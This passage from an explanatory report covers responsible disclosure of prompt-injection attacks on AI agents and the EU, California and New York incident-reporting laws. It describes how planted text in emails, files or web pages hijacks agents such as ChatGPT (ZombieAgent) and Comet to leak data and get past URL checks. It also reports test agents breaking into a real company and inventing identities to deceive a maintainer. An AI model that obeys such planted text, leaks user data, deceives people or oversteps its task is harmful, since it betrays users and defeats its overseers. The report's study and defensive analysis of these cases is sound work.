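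Leaving out the retailer's name protects the researcher and the retailer's reputation more than it protects shoppers, who can't avoid the assistant or press the retailer to fix it if they don't know which one it is. The report mentions a product comparison feature, a list of sources and an unprotected search box, which might help a determined attacker narrow down which retailer it is. Rein gave other companies a useful warning about their own assistants, but the deadline put little public pressure on the retailer that had missed it.

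### The argument against private disclosure

Some researchers think private reporting is the wrong approach to prompt injection altogether. The fullest statement of this view is *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, an April 2025 post on mbgsec, the blog of Zenity's chief technology officer, Michael Bargury.

The post argues that a private report achieves little when the vendor can't remove the flaw. The vendor can block the prompt in the report, but researchers will find another, often on the same day. When users hear that the vendor has fixed the problem, they become less careful, even though an attacker can hijack the agent as easily as before. Private reporting also hides the examples that would help people decide how much power to give an agent, and lets vendors avoid public scrutiny of the risks they have chosen to take.

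The post recommends treating a successful prompt like malware. When security teams find new malware, they tell one another as soon as possible, usually by sharing its hash, a short code that identifies the file. They don't privately report each new piece to Microsoft or Apple as a flaw in the operating system.

The comparison is weaker for planted text. Researchers can publish the hash of a malicious file so that defenders can recognise it without receiving a copy. The hash of a prompt would be nearly useless, because changing one word produces a different hash and the altered text may work just as well. To help defenders, a researcher would have to publish the text or describe it closely, and attackers could use that information too.

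The stronger part of the argument is about public awareness. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists attacks on agents from Anthropic, GitHub and Google that Rehberger published on successive days in August 2025. A buyer who sees them together can tell that the weakness is industry-wide, which she would not have learned from separate private reports to the three companies.

The post also concedes that private disclosure is acceptable when a vendor can fix the problem, and says that reports should concern an agent's architecture rather than a particular prompt. This concession covers many of the attacks called prompt injection, including the one Zenity reported to Perplexity. Perplexity's final fix prevents the agent from opening files on the user's computer, whatever instructions a web page or invitation contains.

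Vendors have closed other specific routes. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* mentions a block in Microsoft Copilot on image addresses, which an attacker could otherwise use to send data out. Forkast describes a flaw in the software around coding agents that did not involve prompt injection. A check in two packages from Vercel trusted programs that it should have rejected, and fixed versions came out on 20 July 2026. Keeping such a flaw secret until the fix is released protects users from an attack that will soon stop working.

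These fixes often cover less than they first appear to. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI first added a check on web addresses in December 2023. Rehberger later found ways around it, and found that ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps lacked it. ZombieAgent bypassed a later restriction. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT data leakage via a hidden outbound channel* then described another way to leak data, through the environment in which ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI's newer protection checks whether information from a conversation is about to be sent out. When it detects such a transfer, OpenAI either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer.

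Even a complete repair may not last. According to The Decoder, Zenity says vendors often loosen strict limits under competitive pressure. That is a good reason to eventually publish the details of a repair, so that others can check whether it is still in place.

A researcher can satisfy most of both arguments by disclosing the general weakness first and the specific attack route later. She can immediately warn the public that an agent follows planted text and should not have access to confidential files, then keep the route private until the vendor's fix works or the deadline passes. Rehberger did almost the reverse in October 2025, when he published the route and withheld the wording of the planted text. Anthropic could have closed the route, so keeping it private would probably have protected users more than withholding the wording did. But Anthropic had told him the report was out of scope,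 so he had little reason to expect a fix.

### What is known about attacks after publication

The researchers' accounts of the attacks on Cowork, Comet, ChatGPT and the shopping assistant describe their own demonstrations and identify no victims. It is therefore unclear whether publication led anyone to use these attacks, or whether criminals had already found them.

Some later descriptions are stronger than the evidence supports. In a press release, Radware (2026) quoted its vice president for threat intelligence as saying that agents create a blind spot "that attackers are already exploiting". The release's legal notice gives the same claim as an example of a forward-looking statement, which actual results might not match. An OECD incident database entry, *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), then stated in a summary labelled as AI-generated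 that data thefts "had already occurred". Radware's technical post describes no such thefts.

Smaller errors spread in the same way. Rehberger found a flaw in Claude's code interpreter, but Security Boulevard and Apostol both place it in Claude Code. On 30 October 2025, mbgsec's *Claude Pirate* (2025) stated that Anthropic would not fix the flaw, but Anthropic reversed its position that same day. Someone deciding whether to switch off a product should read the researcher's own account and look for later updates.

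The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because these attacks are hard to see from outside. Radware notes that ZombieAgent ran on OpenAI's servers, so a victim company would find no trace of the data theft in its own network logs. The vendor is in a much better position to look. Anthropic, for example, may be able to search for files that left one customer's sandbox and arrived in another customer's account. A vendor that announces a fix could also say whether it has searched for earlier attacks and how far back its records go, so that customers know whether to investigate too.

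### Why security firms publish

Many of the firms that publish these attacks sell protection against them. Radware ends its technical post by inviting readers to try its "Agentic Protection" and contact its sales staff. Alongside its account of the attack, PromptArmor offers a free guide to Cowork's controls that may bring it customers. Dramatic findings with memorable names attract attention from buyers and journalists, so these firms have a reason to emphasise the worst outcome and say little about the conditions it requires.

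A firm's interests can also affect its conclusions. Rein's project set out to show that gateways, which inspect the text going into and out of a model, do not protect agents well enough. Its report recommends tools that monitor what the agent does. The argument is sensible because a gateway can't detect every action an agent takes after it accepts a request. But an experiment with one retailer's assistant can't show how often gateways fail elsewhere, or that a monitoring product would have stopped this attack.

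Firms that profit from attention also do useful work, and without them fewer people would be paid to look for flaws in AI agents. Perplexity reproduced Zenity's attack, rated it critical and changed Comet in response. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how Salt Labs, part of a company that sells security for software interfaces, got the agent Manus to run code hidden in an email. Manus warned the user only after the code had run. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty and published its findings after the fix.

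Nonprofits also have their own aims. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, showed that an attacker could run code through an AI agent asked to check untrusted software for security problems. The institute used this result to argue that governments should reconsider using such agents in national security and critical infrastructure. The demonstration is evidence that the attack is possible, but the case for the policy also depends on other factors, such as how well operators can isolate the agents.

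### A short test for a published attack

Readers can check most reports, whoever wrote them, by asking six questions. The table applies them to ZombieAgent, using Radware's technical post and press release.

| Question | Why it matters | Answer for ZombieAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did the researchers attack? | The product may have changed since | The post gives dates in September 2025 but no model version; the press release says "all ChatGPT models" |
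| Did the attack work with default settings? | An unusual setting means fewer people are at risk | Partly: memory was on by default, but the user had to connect Gmail or another service |
| What did the user have to do? | More steps give her more chances to avoid the attack | Ask for help with Gmail, or share a malicious file |
| How many attempts succeeded? | One success may have been lucky | "100% success rate", with no number of attempts |
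| How did the vendor respond? | A fix suggests that the vendor accepted the finding | OpenAI fixed it on 16 December 2025, without a public explanation |
| Has anyone else repeated it? | This guards against mistakes and exaggeration | Yes, the bounty platform Bugcrowd reproduced it on 30 September 2025 |

According to Radware's technical post, its main attack works only after the user asks ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, much as EchoLeak's victim had to ask Copilot a question. Yet Radware calls the attack "zero-click" and says in its press release that it needs no user interaction. Someone who has never connected ChatGPT to her mailbox is not exposed to the email attack, but she couldn't tell this from the term "zero-click".

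The success rate is harder to use. Five successes in five attempts would give a rate of 100 per cent, but the true rate could still be as low as 55 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 50 successes in 50 attempts, that lower limit would be 94 per cent. Radware also gives the figure for one upgraded version of the attack, so it may not apply to the versions that alter ChatGPT's memory or spread through a victim's contacts.

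Bugcrowd's reproduction is the strongest evidence in the report. It happened before OpenAI received the case, and Bugcrowd had no obvious reason to exaggerate a flaw in a client's product, but Radware doesn't specify which of the attacks Bugcrowd repeated. A reader can be fairly confident that at least one attack worked against ChatGPT in September 2025 and that OpenAI thought it serious enough to fix. The report gives no comparable support for the claim that attackers were already using it.

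## What the law requires to be reported

Companies have mostly decided for themselves whether to disclose a flaw, as Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Get Ready*. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report some flaws within 24 hours. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports of certain serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027.

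These duties mostly begin after something has gone wrong. The Cyber Resilience Act's main duty starts when an attacker has used a flaw, and the two state laws mainly cover deaths, injuries and catastrophes. If a researcher shows a vendor that its agent leaks secret keys, and the vendor knows of no misuse, none of the four laws currently requires the vendor to report the flaw.

### Flaws that attackers are already using

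*Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), part of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers to report any "actively exploited vulnerability". This applies when a manufacturer establishes that a malicious actor has used a flaw in its product to cause a security breach. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, exclude flaws found through good-faith testing. The unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu adds that a manufacturer can handle a flaw in the normal way if it patches the flaw before anyone exploits it.

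Suppose the vendor of Wren, the fictional browser agent, learns at 09:00 on a Monday that a criminal has stolen bank statements by planting text in invoices. The vendor has until 09:00 on Tuesday to send an early warning, which can be little more than a list of the EU countries where it knows Wren is available. By 09:00 on Thursday, it must describe the flaw and the attack in general terms and explain what users can do. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available, so if that takes 60 days, the vendor has until day 74.

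The vendor sends these reports through a single online platform to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also tell the affected users, and all users where appropriate, what they can do to protect themselves. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this notice, but the CSIRT may inform users itself if the vendor is too slow.

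Manufacturers must also report severe incidents. The recitals describe these as incidents in the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance, such as an attacker slipping malicious code into the channel that delivers a product's updates. The article is broader and covers any incident that could harm a product's ability to protect sensitive data. A hijacked agent that emails out private files might fit the article, but it fits the recitals less well.

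According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the reporting period can start with a customer complaint or a press report as well as an internal discovery. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for exploited flaws, but the duty to report continues after they stop supporting a product. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, notes that the duty also covers products that were on the market before 11 December 2027, when most of the Act's other obligations begin.

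### Installed agents and hosted agents

The Act may not apply to an agent that runs entirely on the vendor's servers. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises guidance that the European Commission published in July. Under that guidance, a product is in scope if users receive software and can run it on their own systems, while software that runs remotely is usually out of scope. People install ChatGPT Atlas and Claude Code, so the Act probably covers them, but it probably doesn't cover an agent that people can reach only through a website.

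The vendor's servers still count as part of an installed product if the manufacturer designed the remote processing, or took responsibility for its design, and the product can't perform one of its functions without it. Anthropic's servers seem to meet this test for Claude Code, which needs Anthropic's model to work. If Wren uses a model licensed from another company, it is less clear that Wren's vendor was responsible for the model's design.

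Orrick explains that free, open-source software normally isn't "placed on the market", but can be if its maker uses it to earn money from other products or services. A free code-review tool that sends its work to a paid model might meet that condition. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), organisations that support open-source projects can also have to report, to the extent that they are involved in a product's development.

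Once an attacker has used a product to take someone's data, the vendor would have a weak case for arguing that prompt injection is a known limit of language models and not a flaw in its product, because the reporting duty exists to tell authorities and users about such attacks. The Commission has indicated it may issue guidance on how the Act interacts with the AI Act.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

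Article 55 of the AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2025, these developers have had to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. A small company that builds a browser agent on someone else's model wouldn't normally have this duty, because it applies to the model's developer.

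Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, to report serious incidents. According to Latham & Watkins, these providers report to national market surveillance authorities. A general browser agent isn't obviously high-risk, though it might become so if a company offered it for selecting job applicants.

2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025) lists deaths, serious harm to health and disruption of critical infrastructure among serious incidents. The EU AI Act also includes serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A theft of private email might be a breach of those rules, but a vendor could reasonably doubt it.

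Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or ten days after a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission originally expected the duty to apply from August 2026. An omnibus law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the main rules to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, includes the later date in its timeline of the amended Act. Even if Article 73 formally kept its original date, providers would have little to report before the rules on high-risk systems apply.

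### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

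Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or steals or changes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

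A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions but sets a shorter deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. Developers can't postpone this deadline as easily as California's, because the 72 hours can start before an internal investigation reaches a firm conclusion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk.

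California and New York can fine only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, for failing to report. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### The duties side by side

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | To whom | Deadline | What users or the public learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
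| Cyber Resilience Act: exploited flaw | Manufacturer of a covered product | A malicious actor has used the flaw | CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours; 72 hours; 14 days after a fix or workaround | Affected users must be told; ENISA can list fixed flaws publicly with the manufacturer's agreement |
| Cyber Resilience Act: severe incident | Same | Harm, or possible harm, to the product's security | Same | 24 hours; 72 hours; one month after the 72-hour report | Affected users must be told |
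| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay | No general duty to tell users |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 or 2 in graver cases | No general duty to tell users |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
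| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |

Other laws may apply to the same event. If an agent leaks personal data, for example, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, can require the organisation responsible for the data to notify a regulator within 72 hours.

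### A researcher shows that a coding agent leaks keys

Suppose a researcher privately shows a vendor that planted text makes its coding agent publish secret keys, as Guan did with Anthropic's review tool in 2025. The vendor reproduces the attack and rates it critical, but knows of no misuse. None of the reporting duties in the table applies. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a report only if a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, the AI Act only if there has been a serious incident, and the state laws only for something far worse than a leaked key.

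If a customer reports that someone has stolen her keys and the vendor traces the theft to the flaw, the vendor then has 24 hours to send an early warning, provided the Cyber Resilience Act covers the product. But the vendor may never find enough evidence to link the theft to the flaw, especially if the attacker has deleted the agent's comment containing the keys. In that case, the vendor has no duty to report the flaw, even though criminals could be using it.

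The gap will narrow on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to start publishing information about a flaw once they have released a security update for it, even if nobody has exploited it. A duty like this could have helped users who had pinned an old version of Anthropic's tool, because Anthropic had blocked a command and so had a change to announce. It is less likely to help when a vendor only edits a README file, because there may be no security update to trigger it.

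### An agent enters a real company's systems during a test

In the other case, a developer tests an unreleased model in a hacking exercise, and the agent breaks into a real company, much as Claude models did in 2026. The Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't require the developer to report this, because the model isn't yet on the market and the flaws were in the company's systems, not in the agent's own software.

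It is less clear whether the maker of the software that the agent broke into has to report, because the maker must decide whether an AI agent in a test that went wrong is a "malicious actor". The agent's developer meant no harm, but the exemption for good-faith testing covers work that promotes the security of the system's owner, and the owner here never agreed to a test. If the agent put malicious code into the software's updates, the maker would have a much clearer duty to report a severe incident.

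Article 55 of the AI Act could apply if the break-in caused serious harm, although it is unclear how far the duty covers unreleased models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act clearly cover them. Both require incident reports to include whether the incident involved internal use of a model. They also require large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default.

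An ordinary break-in still wouldn't meet either state's definition of a critical safety incident. The closest category covers an agent that deceives its own developer. In AISI's July test, the agent invented identities to deceive an open-source maintainer, which wouldn't count. An agent that hid its break-in from its developer's monitoring might count, if the deception also showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

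| Law | Researcher's demonstration, no known misuse | Break-in by an unreleased agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | No | Probably not for the agent's developer; unclear for the maker of the software it attacked |
| AI Act, Article 55 | No | Unclear; requires serious harm |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | Usually not; unclear if the agent deceived its developer |

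The reporting duty also depends on who runs the test. AISI is not a frontier developer, so neither state law would require it to report an incident in its own testing. The model's developer would have to report the incident once it learned what had happened.

### Whether reporting should be compulsory

The main argument for compulsory reporting is that voluntary disclosure has been unreliable. Anthropic, Google and GitHub all paid for reports of leaking coding agents without publishing an advisory. When it passed SB 53, the California Legislature similarly found that not all developers reported safety information consistently or in enough detail.

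A regulator can also see patterns that a single vendor can't. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting partly as an early warning system. Early warnings would be useful for prompt injection, because the same planted text may work on agents from several companies, and these companies seldom share flaw reports with one another.

Reporting deadlines do less to speed up detection than disclosure, and slow detection accounted for most of the delay over Anthropic's January break-in. A 15-day deadline would have brought the news forward by about a month at most, and under SB 53 the report would have gone to a state office, not the public.

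The strongest objection to early reporting is that it collects details of unfixed flaws in one place. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* calls this registry "an extraordinary target". The Cyber Resilience Act limits the danger by requiring only general information in the first 72 hours. Manufacturers can also mark a report as sensitive, and the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page says the CSIRT that first receives it can delay passing it to others in exceptional circumstances.

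Those limits don't remove the risk, because a skilled attacker may be able to write new planted text from even a general description. But this duty begins only when at least one attacker is already using a flaw, so secrecy protects users less than it would for an unexploited flaw. The objection would be much stronger against a law that required vendors to report every flaw within a day of a researcher's email.

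The reporting thresholds in the state laws are too high to cover ordinary theft. If planted text hijacked 10,000 agents and each victim lost $50,000, the total loss would be $500 million, half of the $1 billion threshold. The thresholds make sense for laws about catastrophes and spare regulators thousands of minor reports, but they also make these laws an unreliable way to learn when agents are stealing from their users.

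The Cyber Resilience Act is better suited to that purpose, because it sets no minimum loss for reporting and requires vendors to notify users. Its coverage is weak for hosted products and for flaws not known to have been exploited. It may also discourage vendors from looking for attacks, since the reporting deadline runs only from when they become aware of one.

### Official guidance and enforcement so far

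Mandatory reporting under the EU Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), and the reporting platform opened the same day (cyberresilienceact.eu, *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting*, 2026). The Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Act isn't binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities that supervise products to follow it.

The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form for Article 73 of the AI Act in September 2025. A separate EU proposal would create a shared entry point for incident reports under several laws. The Council of the EU was still working on a compromise text in mid-2026, so vendors can't yet count on filing one report for all of those laws.

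Members of the public and developers can both report critical safety incidents through California's online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. A researcher who finds an ordinary prompt injection flaw would still need to go to the vendor. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so its rules may become broader than the statute.

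Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the state laws work. Both states exempt incident reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that California will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. The yearly summaries won't name companies, so the public can't easily tell whether a company reported any of the 2026 test incidents unless it announces that it filed a report.
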